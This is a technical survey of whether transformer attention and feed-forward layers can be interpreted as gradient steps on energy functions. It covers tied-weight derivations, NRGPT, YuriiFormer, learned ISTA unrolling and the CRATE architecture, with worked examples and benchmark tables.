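Suppose an update u(x) is a gradient step on an energy E, so u = −η∇E. The derivative of its first entry with respect to x₂ is −η ∂²E/∂x₂∂x₁, and the derivative of its second entry with respect to x₁ is −η ∂²E/∂x₁∂x₂. These are equal because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The same holds for every pair of entries, so the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is symmetric. Without symmetry, the update would point downhill on balance around some closed loop, which is impossible because E must return to its starting value. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, an energy exists.

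An untied attention head generally fails this test. In the example with patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), let OV be a quarter turn and leave Q and K as identity matrices. The update at (1, 0) is then (−0.269, 0.731). The derivative of its first entry with respect to x₂ is −0.197, and the derivative of its second entry with respect to x₁ is +0.197. Because these derivatives differ, no function of x has this update as its gradient.

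For a general head with the context held fixed, the Jacobian is

J = (1/τ) · OV · C · (QᵀK)ᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix of the context tokens under the attention weights. If QᵀK has a rank of at least two, J is symmetric for every possible context only when OV is a multiple of QᵀK. The multiple must also be positive, or the head moves uphill. So, apart from a scale factor, the tie that Xu and colleagues derive is necessary for a single head as well as sufficient.

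The gradient descent layer that von Oswald and colleagues set by hand takes a gradient step on the weights of a linear model, but no energy over the whole token vector produces its update. The layer changes only each token's target entry, by an amount that depends on the input entries. The input entries never change, so their update has zero derivative with respect to the target, and the Jacobian of the update over the whole token is asymmetric. An energy exists only if the inputs are treated as constants and the targets alone make up the state.

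### What the energy holds fixed

Even with tied weights, Xu's result concerns one token at a time, whereas a transformer layer updates all the tokens at once. For example, suppose two tokens both equal (1, 0), and a single head has τ = 1 and a QᵀK that rotates vectors by a quarter turn, sending (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both patterns are then (0, 1), and the energy of the second token is −log 2, or −0.693. The layer moves this token to (1, 1), which lowers its energy to −1.693 if the patterns are held fixed. But the first token has also moved to (1, 1), so both patterns are now (−1, 1), and the recomputed energy is −0.693 again. Each further layer with the same weights lowers the energy computed with its starting patterns, but the energy returns to −0.693 when the patterns are recomputed.

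A causal attention layer that passes information between tokens cannot be a plain gradient step on any single function of the whole sequence, including the sum of the tokens' energies. The causal mask lets a later token's update depend on an earlier token but not the reverse, so the Jacobian over all tokens is asymmetric whatever the weights.

The energy function also changes from layer to layer, because each layer has its own Q and K. Unless the layers share weights, a step that lowers one layer's energy may not lower the next layer's.

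Position encodings also complicate the derivation. Llama models, the baseline in Xu's experiments, use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Differentiating the energy then rotates the values too, which standard attention does not do. Because this would give every pair of tokens its own value vector, Xu and colleagues switched to an encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between tokens from each attention score. The penalty does not depend on x, so it changes the weights but not the form of the gradient. Separate value vectors for each pair look avoidable for a plain low-rank QᵀK, since a layer could rotate each value by its own position and undo the query's rotation on the output.

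Normalization also makes a standard layer differ from a gradient step. A standard layer computes its update from a rescaled copy of the state and adds the update to the original. If the energy included a rescaling to length one, the chain rule would remove the part of the gradient that points along the state. In the example, a true gradient step from (1, 0) would give (1, 0.269), while the layer gives (1.731, 0.269).

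### One energy for all the tokens

Yang and colleagues look for a single energy over the whole sequence. They consider the encoder, the kind of transformer without a causal mask. For token vectors y₁, …, yₙ, their attention energy is

E₁ = −Σᵢⱼ exp(−½|yᵢ − yⱼ|²) + ½ Σᵢ |yᵢ|²

The first sum pulls nearby tokens together and has almost no effect on distant ones, while the second keeps all the tokens near the origin. Yang and colleagues apply the tangent argument again, to the exponential terms, and then take a gradient step that divides each token's gradient by its own curvature, which produces the softmax denominator. The result is a softmax average over all the tokens, with an extra factor exp(−½|yⱼ|²) that cancels if the tokens have equal lengths. All tokens move at once, and the energy never rises.

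Learned weights enter the energy through a matrix that transforms every token in the same way before the tokens are compared. QᵀK is therefore symmetric, so the attention score from i to j before the softmax equals the score from j to i. Ordinary layers do not have this restriction, and Yang and colleagues leave that case open. They cite work showing that symmetric weights can mimic asymmetric ones if the vectors have more dimensions. This makes the restriction less serious for a new design, but it does not turn an existing asymmetric model into a descent method.

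The feed-forward step descends a separate energy E₂, and the attention and feed-forward steps can each undo some of the other's progress. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum of the two energies still falls when the state is far enough from the minimum, but it can oscillate nearby. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) restates their result for a symmetric transformer with shared weights, whose steps only approximately follow the gradient.

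Yang and colleagues ran 12-layer transformers with symmetric weights on two text datasets for sentiment classification. Averaged over 200 test samples, the energy fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. For the trained models, they changed the quadratic term to penalize distance from the input instead of distance from zero. The results suggest that the conditions of the proof, which are hard to check directly, hold on real text. But the models had the required symmetry by design, and the energy fell even with random weights, so the descent came from the architecture rather than training.

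| Derivation | What moves | Does the attention energy have a minimum? | Condition on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsauer and colleagues | one state, with fixed patterns | yes | none on the value matrix, which is outside the energy |
| Yang and colleagues | all tokens | yes | QᵀK symmetric |
| Ren and colleagues, softmax | one token | only if its length is fixed | OV a positive multiple of QᵀK |
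| Xu and colleagues | one token | no | OV equal to QᵀK |

### Query-key matrices in trained models

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how symmetric QᵀK is in trained models. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. The paper's score compares the squared sizes of the two parts, and is positive if the symmetric part is larger and about zero for a randomly initialized matrix.

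In model families including BERT, GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, QᵀK was consistently more symmetric in encoders than in decoders, which predict the next token. Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. An encoder learns to predict missing tokens from the tokens on both sides, so token i helps predict token j and j helps predict i, and the two resulting updates to QᵀK are roughly transposes of each other. In next-token prediction, only earlier tokens help predict later ones, so the updates aren't paired this way.

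They also trained 12-layer encoders and decoders from scratch. The decoders learned almost no symmetry, and their middle layers became strongly antisymmetric. Starting encoders with symmetric matrices usually sped up training, but the matrices lost some of that symmetry during training. The joint energy of Yang and colleagues is therefore at best an approximation for encoders, and it does not describe the decoders behind today's chatbots.

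These measurements do not count against Xu's energy, which allows any QᵀK because it holds the context fixed. For that energy, the relevant comparison is between OV and QᵀK, which anyone could compute from an open model's weights. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that value matrices in practice need not have the form their theorem requires. They suggest the extra freedom may let a model find a better optimization path, but a head whose Jacobian is asymmetric does not follow the gradient of their energy.

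### An energy can always be found

A function that is linear in the state can account for any single update. If it may also depend on the layer's input h, as Xu's energy does, it can account for the updates on every input. For a layer that computes h + f(h), define

E(x) = −x·f(h)

One descent step of size one from x = h reproduces the layer exactly, even if its weights are random. A whole network also has an energy that falls at every layer, since we can use the number of remaining layers. We therefore learn nothing about a network from the fact that some energy exists.

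Xu's energy is more informative than the linear energy −x·f(h) because x appears inside the softmax, so the energy determines how the update changes when the state changes and the context stays fixed. In the two-pattern example, the first step adds (0.731, 0.269), and a second step against the same patterns adds (0.812, 0.188) because the state now matches the first pattern better. The linear energy would add (0.731, 0.269) again. An ordinary transformer never takes this second step, because the next layer has new matrices and a new context. The prediction can still be tested by perturbing the query alone and checking whether the Jacobian of the update is symmetric.

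Calling a head a preconditioned gradient step also means little if the preconditioner can be any matrix. When QᵀK is invertible, there is always a matrix P such that OV = P·QᵀK, even if OV does not equal QᵀK. The resulting step may increase the energy. With P equal to minus the identity, the state in the example moves from (1, 0) to (0.269, −0.269), and the energy without the quadratic term rises from −1.313 to −0.729. A preconditioner guarantees descent for small steps only if it is positive definite, which means that the rescaled direction always keeps a downhill component.

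*YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet) treats the value matrix as a learned modulation of this kind. Attention with identity matrices climbs the paper's interaction energy, Σᵢⱼ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ). The paper does not claim that a transformer consistently minimizes or maximizes a fixed energy, because a learned value matrix can make tokens attract or repel each other. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses the same energy but describes the layers as "learned negative-gradient oracles", components that return a downhill direction when queried. Since attention with identity matrices goes uphill, the direction can be downhill only if the learned matrices make it so. The description is therefore a hypothesis about trained weights, and testing it requires fixing the energy and the permitted preconditioners before examining the network.

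## Language models built from energy-descent layers

A designer can also fix the energy in advance by choosing an energy function and using its gradient as the network's layer. After training, one can measure how much this constraint reduces prediction quality.

### One energy at every depth

*Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes how this network restores an image with half of its patches hidden. Each patch is a token, and the network applies one block repeatedly to all the tokens. The block computes the gradient of a global energy, which has an attention part and a Hopfield part. The energy falls with every application and has a lower bound. The hidden patches have to change a lot, while the visible ones should hardly change.

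This design suits filling in missing words, where every token may attend to every other, but it fails at predicting the next word. Suppose the sequence has two tokens with states g₁ and g₂, and the energy contains the attention term −g₁·Jg₂, where J is a learned matrix. The derivative of this term with respect to g₁ is −Jg₂, so descent moves token 1 by an amount that depends on token 2, which is the word the network has to predict at token 1.

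In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) avoid the leak by giving each token A an energy of its own:

E_A = −(1/β) Σₖ log Σ_{B<A} exp(β g_B·Jₖg_A) + F(g_A)

Here g_A is the token's state after normalization, k runs over the heads, and F is a feed-forward energy. The inner sum includes only earlier tokens. Each token is updated to lower its own energy, without accounting for the effect on later tokens' energies. A single block performs every step with the same weights. A token's state starts as the embedding of the current word, and the network predicts the next word from the final state.

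The update is

x_A ← x_A − η ∂E_A/∂g_A

where x_A is the state before normalization and η is a matrix, which may be learned. Plain gradient descent on x_A would differentiate with respect to x_A and use a single number for η. The choice of derivative does little harm. In the earlier two-pattern example, the true gradient step through the normalization lowers the energy of the rescaled state from −1.313 to −1.367, and the standard layer's step lowers it to −1.349.

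The matrix η matters more. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that the energy eventually falls if η is a positive multiple of the normalization's scaling factors. In their proof, the first token has nothing before it, so its energy falls until its normalized state settles. The second token then has a fixed context, so it settles too, and so on along the sequence. A later token's energy can rise while earlier tokens are still settling.

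Dehmamy and colleagues trained a model on nested arithmetic with η equal to the identity and 30 steps. Its energy was lower at the end than at the start on every sequence they examined, although the energy of individual tokens fluctuated along the way. Their language models take 6 or 12 steps on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, which leaves few steps for the tokens to settle one after another. These models also use a learned η, for which there is no proof that the energy decreases. Dehmamy and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for gradient descent do not necessarily produce the best models.

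Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, examined a released NRGPT model with six steps and a learned η. The energy often fell, but not at every step. In their example sentences, it levelled off by the fifth step and jumped at the sixth. In three sets of reading data, people took longer to read words with higher fifth-step energy, even after accounting for how predictable each word was. With the sixth-step energy, this relation reversed in two of the three datasets. The energy therefore carries some information about the text, but the sixth step does not seem to continue the same settling process.

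### What the NRGPT constraint costs

Dehmamy and colleagues compared NRGPT with an ordinary GPT and a recurrent GPT. Like NRGPT, the recurrent GPT applies one block repeatedly, but its block need not be the gradient of any function. NRGPT differs from an ordinary GPT in both its shared weights and its energy, and the recurrent baseline helps separate their effects.

NRGPT and the recurrent GPT performed similarly on small tasks. One task was to evaluate expressions such as SUM(2, MAX(4,13,1), MEDIAN(5,3,16)), with sums taken modulo 20. The recurrent GPT needed about 23,000 parameters to pass 80% accuracy, and the two NRGPT variants needed about 24,000 and 30,000. On the works of Shakespeare, their losses were similar, and large NRGPT models overfitted less.

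The larger test used OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The table gives the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) on held-out text.

| Model | Loss at equal width (parameters) | Loss at about equal size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 2.92 (124M) | 2.93 (124M) |
| Recurrent GPT | 3.45 (85M) | 3.08 (126M) |
| NRGPT | 3.47 (90M) | 3.30 (128M) |

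At equal width, sharing the weights raises the loss by about 0.53, and making the block a gradient adds about 0.01, which is less than the variation between training runs. At equal size, the recurrent GPT uses a wider block and makes up most of the increase from weight sharing. NRGPT makes up less, and the energy constraint accounts for 0.22 of its remaining 0.37 gap to the ordinary GPT. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. At this size it is about 19 for the ordinary GPT and 27 for NRGPT. NRGPT is therefore comparable to a recurrent GPT on the small tasks and at equal width, but the ordinary GPT is clearly better on web text.

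Some of the gap may be due to tuning, since Dehmamy and colleagues found NRGPT more sensitive to its hyperparameters. Each NRGPT step needs up to twice the computation of a recurrent GPT step. The extra computation comes from the feed-forward part, where differentiating through both factors of the energy adds a second small network to the usual one.

NRGPT scored highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 29.3% against 28.0% for GPT and 26.0% for the recurrent GPT. Guessing among four options gives 25%. Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about scores this low, and the models' ranking on MMLU contradicts their ranking by loss.

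### Tied layers in a Llama-style model

Xu and colleagues impose a looser constraint, in which each layer has its own energy and only the weight ties within a layer remain. They built Llama-style language models with 86 to 162 million parameters and replaced the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both. They trained all the models on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, code and other text, using the number of tokens that is best for the Llama baseline of each size. They then compared test perplexity.

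Tying the attention matrices barely changed the perplexity, while tying the feed-forward layers raised it more. Widening the feed-forward layers to match the baseline's parameter count improved the results modestly but required more computation. These comparisons may understate how well the tied models can perform, because Xu and colleagues mostly used settings tuned for Llama, and a later sweep suggested that the tied models do better with higher learning rates.

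If a layer is one descent step, a second step on the same energy may help, even though it adds no parameters. This differs from running the layer twice because the context and the gate stay fixed. In the earlier one-number example with h = 2, the first step gives 6. The second step gives 6 + 2·6 = 18, whereas running the whole layer again gives 6 + 6·6 = 42.

Two inner steps were consistently better than one. With two steps, tied attention could beat the Llama baseline with fewer parameters, and the gap for feed-forward layers narrowed. Running an ordinary layer twice gave little or no benefit, and with attention it could make the model worse, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The smaller size of the tied layers does not explain it either, because feed-forward layers matched to the baseline's parameter count also improved. This is the best evidence in these experiments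 that the energy is useful for design, since repetition consistently helped when the layers were derived from it.

Three or more steps gave no consistent gain. Xu and colleagues suspect that training through many repeated steps is difficult. Another possible reason is that their energies have no minimum unless something limits the length of the state, so additional steps need not bring the token closer to a particular answer. Xu and colleagues also fitted small networks to random functions with ten inputs, using up to eight steps. For the smoothest functions, the test error was 0.0119 with one step, 0.0092 with two, 0.0086 with four and 0.0088 with eight. Eight steps took more than five times the computation of one. For a rougher kind of function, the test error hardly changed with the number of steps.

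Learned preconditioners added little, particularly to layers with one step. Their form is

P = diag(s) + ABᵀ + BAᵀ

where the entries of s are positive and A and B are narrow matrices. P is symmetric, but the last two terms can have negative eigenvalues, so P need not be positive definite and does not guarantee descent. Xu and colleagues do not claim that it approximates the curvature.

A change to the attention score mattered much more. Ordinary attention compares two tokens through QᵀK, which has low rank because the queries and keys are short vectors. Xu and colleagues added a diagonal matrix to this product, so that a head also compares the full vectors entry by entry. Because the energy uses the same matrix to score a token and to decide what to copy from it, the diagonal also lets the head copy a rescaled version of the whole vector. In an ablation, the tied layers needed this term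 to perform well, and one diagonal shared by all heads worked almost as well as a separate one for each.

Models made entirely of tied layers, with two steps and preconditioners, trained stably and reached perplexities comparable to Llama's. At 256 million parameters, the tied models had two extra layers to make up for the parameters that tying removes, and they did slightly better than the baseline. Xu and colleagues did not test the models on downstream tasks or optimize their speed.

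Comparable perplexity shows that a language model can perform about as well under the constraint, but not that ordinary models satisfy it, because a model can often reach a similar loss in more than one way. Transformers also work under other restrictions that don't come from an energy function. Dehmamy and colleagues cite experiments by He and Hofmann (2024), who could largely omit the value and output matrices from transformers without residual connections. Xu and colleagues did not report comparing OV with QᵀK in their trained baselines.

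### Adding momentum to the layers

*YuriiFormer* takes only the form of the update from optimization. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet treat the attention and feed-forward outputs as descent directions and replace plain gradient descent with Nesterov's accelerated method, which keeps a velocity (a running combination of past steps) and evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. Nesterov's method can be much faster than gradient descent on least-squares problems. On the earlier line-fitting problem, a well-tuned version removes about 17% of the error per step in the long run, compared with 4% for gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate.

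In the transformer version, every token has a velocity V as well as its state X, and the attention part of a layer computes

X′ = X + μV

V ← βV + γ Attn(X′)

X ← X + V

The numbers μ, β and γ are learned. The feed-forward part then does the same. Setting μ to zero gives the heavy-ball method, an older form of momentum without the look-ahead. The baseline was nanoGPT, a compact open implementation of GPT, and the models were trained on OpenWebText and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table gives the best validation losses.

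| Update rule | TinyStories, 124M | OpenWebText, 124M | OpenWebText, 354M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 1.106 | 2.990 | 2.758 |
| Heavy ball | 1.083 | 2.925 | 2.705 |
| Nesterov | 1.078 | 2.920 | 2.702 |

On OpenWebText, the smaller Nesterov model has about 7% lower perplexity than the baseline. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a passage, its accuracy is 31.8%, compared with 30.0% for the baseline, with a standard error of 0.5 points on each score. Heavy-ball momentum alone gives nearly all of the improvement in loss, so the look-ahead adds very little.

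The parameter counts in the table omit the second embedding table that each momentum model learns to set the initial velocities. It adds 38.6 million parameters to the smaller model and 51.5 million to the larger. The smaller momentum model is therefore about 31% larger than its baseline, and some of its advantage may come from the additional table.

The Hamiltonian variant's results make it hard to credit the gain to optimization. This variant adapts a method for simulating physical motion, which aims to follow a trajectory, not reach a minimum. It subtracts the attention and feed-forward outputs where the other variants add them, though the learned output matrices can undo this by changing sign. Its best loss on TinyStories was 1.080, almost the same as Nesterov's 1.078. A second running vector per token seems to help under several update rules, whether or not they are optimizers. Zimin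 and colleagues call optimization algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

### Descending an energy over predictions

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), Gladstone and colleagues move the descent out of the layers. A complete transformer reads the context and a candidate prediction ŷ and returns one number, which is low if the two fit together. The model then improves the candidate by gradient descent:

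ŷ ← ŷ − α ∇E(context, ŷ)

where the gradient is with respect to ŷ and α is the step size. As The Decoder explains, the process starts from a random answer and can spend more steps on harder problems. Each step requires a pass through all the layers and a second pass backwards to obtain the gradient. Gladstone and colleagues also use regularization to make the energy smoother and closer to convex, which makes it easier to descend.

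A version that predicts text has to prevent the leak that NRGPT also has to prevent. According to Dehmamy and colleagues, it does this by duplicating the sequence into observed and predicted tokens and using special attention masks to keep them apart.

Gladstone and colleagues report that, during pretraining, their models' performance improves with scale up to 35% faster than that of a strong standard transformer, and that extra computation at inference improves performance by up to 29%. Their models beat existing ones on most downstream tasks, despite the same or worse pretraining performance.

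In these results, the energy is a function of the answer. The transformer that computes it uses standard layers whose matrices are not tied to each other, so the model can improve its predictions by descending this energy even if none of those layers is itself a descent step.

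## Networks built by unrolling a known solver

An unrolled solver is built from a complete algorithm, not just an energy function. Each iteration becomes a layer, and training adjusts numbers that the algorithm would have computed from the problem. Because the intended algorithm is known, researchers can compare the trained layers with it to see what training changed. The best-understood examples come from sparse coding and are older than the transformer.

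### ISTA and its learned version

Sparse coding describes an input x as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. The patterns, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and the code z lists how much of each atom to use. A good code keeps the following function low:

F(z) = ½|x − Dz|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes entries of z to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. Minimizing F is known as the Lasso problem.

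The standard method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. It takes a gradient step on the first term and then shrinks the result:

zₖ₊₁ = S(zₖ + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dzₖ), λ/L)

L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is the largest curvature of the error. The function S(v, θ) moves each entry of v towards zero by θ and sets entries with magnitude below θ to zero. With a step size of 1/L, F never increases.

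Suppose there are three atoms of length one, any two of which have a dot product of 0.8. Let λ be 0.1 and let x be the first atom. The best code is (0.9, 0, 0), because the penalty keeps the first entry below 1. L is 2.6, and ISTA's first step from zero gives (0.35, 0.27, 0.27). The atoms are so similar that ISTA takes 27 steps to bring the last two entries to zero.

The update can also be written as

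zₖ₊₁ = S(Wx + Mzₖ, θ), with W = Dᵀ/L, M = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L

Each iteration is a neural network layer that receives the input x again. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) stopped the iteration after a fixed number of steps and trained W, M and θ, which all the layers share. They trained the network to predict the optimal code, which they computed beforehand with an exact solver. They named the network learned ISTA, or LISTA.

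They tested it against FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that uses momentum, on 10-by-10-pixel patches of natural images. The table gives the squared distance from the optimal code.

| Atoms in the dictionary | FISTA, one step | LISTA, one step | LISTA, three steps | LISTA, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 22 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400 atoms. With 400 atoms, a LISTA iteration can require more computation than a FISTA iteration because M is a 400 × 400 matrix, so LISTA reduces computation by a smaller factor than it reduces iterations.

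Gregor and LeCun attribute the gain to LISTA's narrower task. It only has to work for inputs like those in its training set, while ISTA has to work for every input. In the three-atom example, if every input is a multiple of a single atom, the network can have WD = I, M = 0 and θ = 0.1. One layer then turns the first atom into (0.9, 0, 0), the exact solution.

For an equal mixture of the three atoms, scaled so that its dot product with each atom is 1, the Lasso solution is 0.346 in every entry. This layer gives 0.285, and adding more copies of it doesn't change the answer. The network is perfect on its training distribution but does not solve the Lasso problem outside it.

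### What convergence requires of the weights

Later work asked which weights allow such a network to reach the right answer as it gets deeper. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, gave every layer its own Wₖ, Mₖ and θₖ. Their target was the true sparse code z* behind the input x = Dz*, instead of the Lasso solution, which the penalty pulls towards zero. They proved that if the outputs approach z* for every sufficiently sparse code of bounded size, and the matrices Mₖ stay bounded, then

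Mₖ − (I − WₖD) → 0 and θₖ → 0

The proof looks at a layer deep in the network, where both the incoming and the outgoing state are almost equal to z*. On the nonzero entries, the layer's formula then becomes

(I − Mₖ − WₖD) z* ≈ −θₖ sign(z*)

Doubling z* doubles the left side but leaves the right side unchanged. Since the equation has to hold for both z* and 2z*, both sides must shrink to zero.

A network that respects this coupling at every layer has the update

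zₖ₊₁ = S(zₖ + Wₖ(x − Dzₖ), θₖ)

so each layer corrects the code according to the current reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues also proved that, for sparse enough codes, weights exist that shrink the error by a constant factor per layer, down to a level set by the noise. ISTA is generally slower than this until it has settled on which entries are nonzero.

The experiments used 16-layer networks with 500 atoms and inputs of 250 numbers. The uncoupled network's weights moved towards the coupling in its deeper layers, and its thresholds approached zero. The coupled network reached the same accuracy with fewer parameters.

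The theorem puts few constraints on Wₖ. The gradient direction is Dᵀ(x − Dz), and a coupled layer follows it only if Wₖ is proportional to Dᵀ. The matrix with WD = I satisfies the coupling, and with a threshold of zero it recovers every code in the three-atom example, even though its layers are not gradient steps on F.

Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, reached a stricter conclusion because they kept the Lasso solution as the target. Their layers have the form

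zₖ₊₁ = S(zₖ + αW(x − Dzₖ), βλ)

with α, β and W learned separately for each layer. They considered all inputs whose largest dot product with an atom is 1 in absolute value. If the weights settle as the depth grows, and the outputs approach the Lasso solution uniformly over those inputs, then αW/β approaches Dᵀ. The deep layers become ISTA iterations in which only the step size is learned.

This is because a deep layer must leave every Lasso solution unchanged, and among layers of this form only ISTA steps do. The layer with WD = I does not meet this requirement on the mixture, since it changes the correct value of 0.346 to 0.285. In a 40-layer network trained on a small problem, the last layers learned little more than a step size, as the theorem predicts.

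This result suggested a network with a single learned number per layer, the step size. It did best when λ was high and the codes were very sparse. When λ was low, the full LISTA network, which learns its matrices, was better. Larger steps are safe for sparse codes because only the curvature along the atoms in use matters. In the example, that curvature is 1 for a single atom, compared with 2.6 for the whole dictionary. Once ISTA has removed the two unwanted entries, one step of size 1 lands exactly on 0.9.

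Both theorems describe the limit of infinite depth and assume convergence on a whole class of inputs. A network with a few layers, trained on one distribution, meets neither condition, so its early layers can do almost anything that reduces the training loss.

### Safeguards for learned steps

A step size of 1 is ideal for a late layer if every input uses one atom. On the mixture, repeated steps of that size take each entry from 0 to 0.9, −0.34, 1.44 and −1.21, moving farther from the correct value of 0.346 each time. With ISTA's own step size, 1/2.6, each entry reaches 0.346 in one step. Restricting a network to the exact form of ISTA therefore doesn't guarantee that it solves the problem for every input.

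The training loss can cause the same problem even on familiar inputs. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) compared two ways of learning ISTA's step sizes. Supervised training reduced the distance between the output and the true signal, while unsupervised training reduced the ISTA objective directly. The step sizes learned with supervision did not minimize the objective. The true signal and the objective's minimizer are different vectors, so a network that gets closer to one may move away from the other.

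Ablin and colleagues had already trained on F for this reason. Training can choose ISTA's own weights, so the best weights must do at least as well as ISTA on average. As the depth grows, F at the output therefore approaches its minimum for almost every input that the training distribution can produce. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best weights, and it does not cover inputs from outside that distribution.

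Checking every step gives a guarantee for each input separately. Ablin and colleagues do this in an algorithm called Oracle-ISTA. It lists the atoms that the current code uses, computes the curvature along those atoms alone, and tries the larger step that this curvature allows. If the new code uses no atom outside the list, the step cannot have raised F, and the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise it takes an ordinary ISTA step instead. They proved that the algorithm converges to the solution when the solution is unique, and that after some point the check always succeeds. But finding the curvatures takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries, so they turned to learned step sizes.

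A similar rule works for any learned layer. It computes F after the learned step and after a plain ISTA step, and keeps the iterate with the lower value. Every iteration then makes at least the progress that ISTA guarantees from the same point, whatever the learned weights are. On the mixture, the learned step of size 1 raises F from 0.58 to 1.31 and the plain step lowers it to 0.11, so the rule keeps the plain step. Each layer needs an extra ISTA iteration and two evaluations of F.

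Gregor and LeCun proposed an arrangement that needs less computation, in which the output of a learned network is the starting point for an exact solver. A bad starting point then makes the solver take longer but does not change the final answer. They proposed this for their network based on coordinate descent, which changes one entry of the code at a time. That network was about 20 times faster than the original algorithm when both ran for a few iterations. With many iterations, the original overtook the network if training had started from random matrices.

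A transformer has neither kind of safeguard. It adds every layer's output to the residual stream, whether or not this lowers any objective.

### CRATE, a transformer derived from compression

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, applied unrolling to a whole transformer-like network for images, in which each token represents a patch of the picture. They wanted the tokens to lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces and to take up little room there. Their measure of room is the coding rate, an estimate of the number of bits needed to store the tokens at precision ε. For N tokens of length d, which form the columns of Z, it is

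R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

Rᶜ(Z) is the sum of the rates after projecting the tokens onto each of K subspaces, which have learned bases U₁, …, U_K. The layers should lower

Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z) + λ · (number of nonzero entries in Z)

A low Rᶜ packs the tokens tightly into the subspaces, and a high R stops them from collapsing together. Each layer takes an approximate gradient step on Rᶜ, which produces an attention block, and then an ISTA step with a learned dictionary, which replaces the feed-forward part. Yu and colleagues named the network CRATE and call it a white box because every matrix has a stated purpose.

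In the derived attention block, Uₖᵀ serves as the query, key and value matrix of head k, and Uₖ as the output matrix. These matrices satisfy the ties that Xu and colleagues derived from their energy. But Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) showed in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* that the derivation from Rᶜ contains an approximation that reverses the direction of the step. Expanding the matrix inverse in the gradient of Rᶜ as a series gives a term that shrinks the tokens and a smaller correction, resembling attention, that enlarges them. The CRATE layer keeps the correction and drops the shrinking term.

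One example has a single token, a number z, and constants chosen so that Rᶜ = ½ log(1 + z²). An exact gradient step of size one moves z from 1 to 0.5 and lowers Rᶜ from 0.35 to 0.11. The attention block instead moves z from 1 to 2 and raises Rᶜ to 0.80. Hu and colleagues also found that every block raised Rᶜ in a stack of 12 attention blocks with random weights and random input. Yet if the context is held fixed, this block is a descent step on the energy of Xu and colleagues. A layer can therefore decrease one function while increasing the function from which its designers derived it.

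The ISTA block might still make up for this, so the layers could lower the objective overall. Yu and colleagues measured two terms of the objective, Rᶜ and the number of nonzero entries, in CRATE models trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Both terms fell from layer to layer in most cases, although the number of nonzero entries rose at the last layer. The decrease was much stronger in trained models than in an untrained one, which did not lower the terms effectively.

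Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and found instead that its value at nearly every layer increased as training went on. With random weights, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and discards information it needs for classification.

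The two studies used different images and model sizes, and Yu and colleagues left out R, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Neither study shows a trained network steadily lowering the complete objective. In Hu's measurements, each layer has its own subspaces, so the objective changes with depth, and a falling curve may partly reflect that change.

CRATE was designed to descend a compression objective, but training puts little pressure on it to do so, because the training loss is classification error. Jastrzębski and colleagues showed that blocks in residual networks tend to descend the training loss, even in networks not designed as optimizers. No similar argument shows that training preserves CRATE's descent on the compression objective.

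### What later versions of CRATE gave up

The published CRATE already departs from its derivation by replacing the output matrices Uₖ with a separately learned matrix. Hu and colleagues trained it and three variants. The table gives the classification accuracy of each in percent.

| Attention block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| As derived | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| Sign reversed, so that it lowers Rᶜ | 81.52 | 55.11 |
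| Joint output matrix transposed | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| Output matrix learned separately (published CRATE) | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Correcting the sign helps, which is some evidence that the objective is useful for design. Transposing the output matrix helps more, although the objective does not imply this change. Hu and colleagues list the weaker performance of the more faithful version as a limitation of their study.

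On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues reported 70.8% accuracy for a CRATE model with 22.8 million parameters, against 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer with 22.1 million. Increasing CRATE to 77.6 million parameters added only half a percentage point. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attributed the poor scaling to the ISTA block and changed it in three ways to make CRATE-α.

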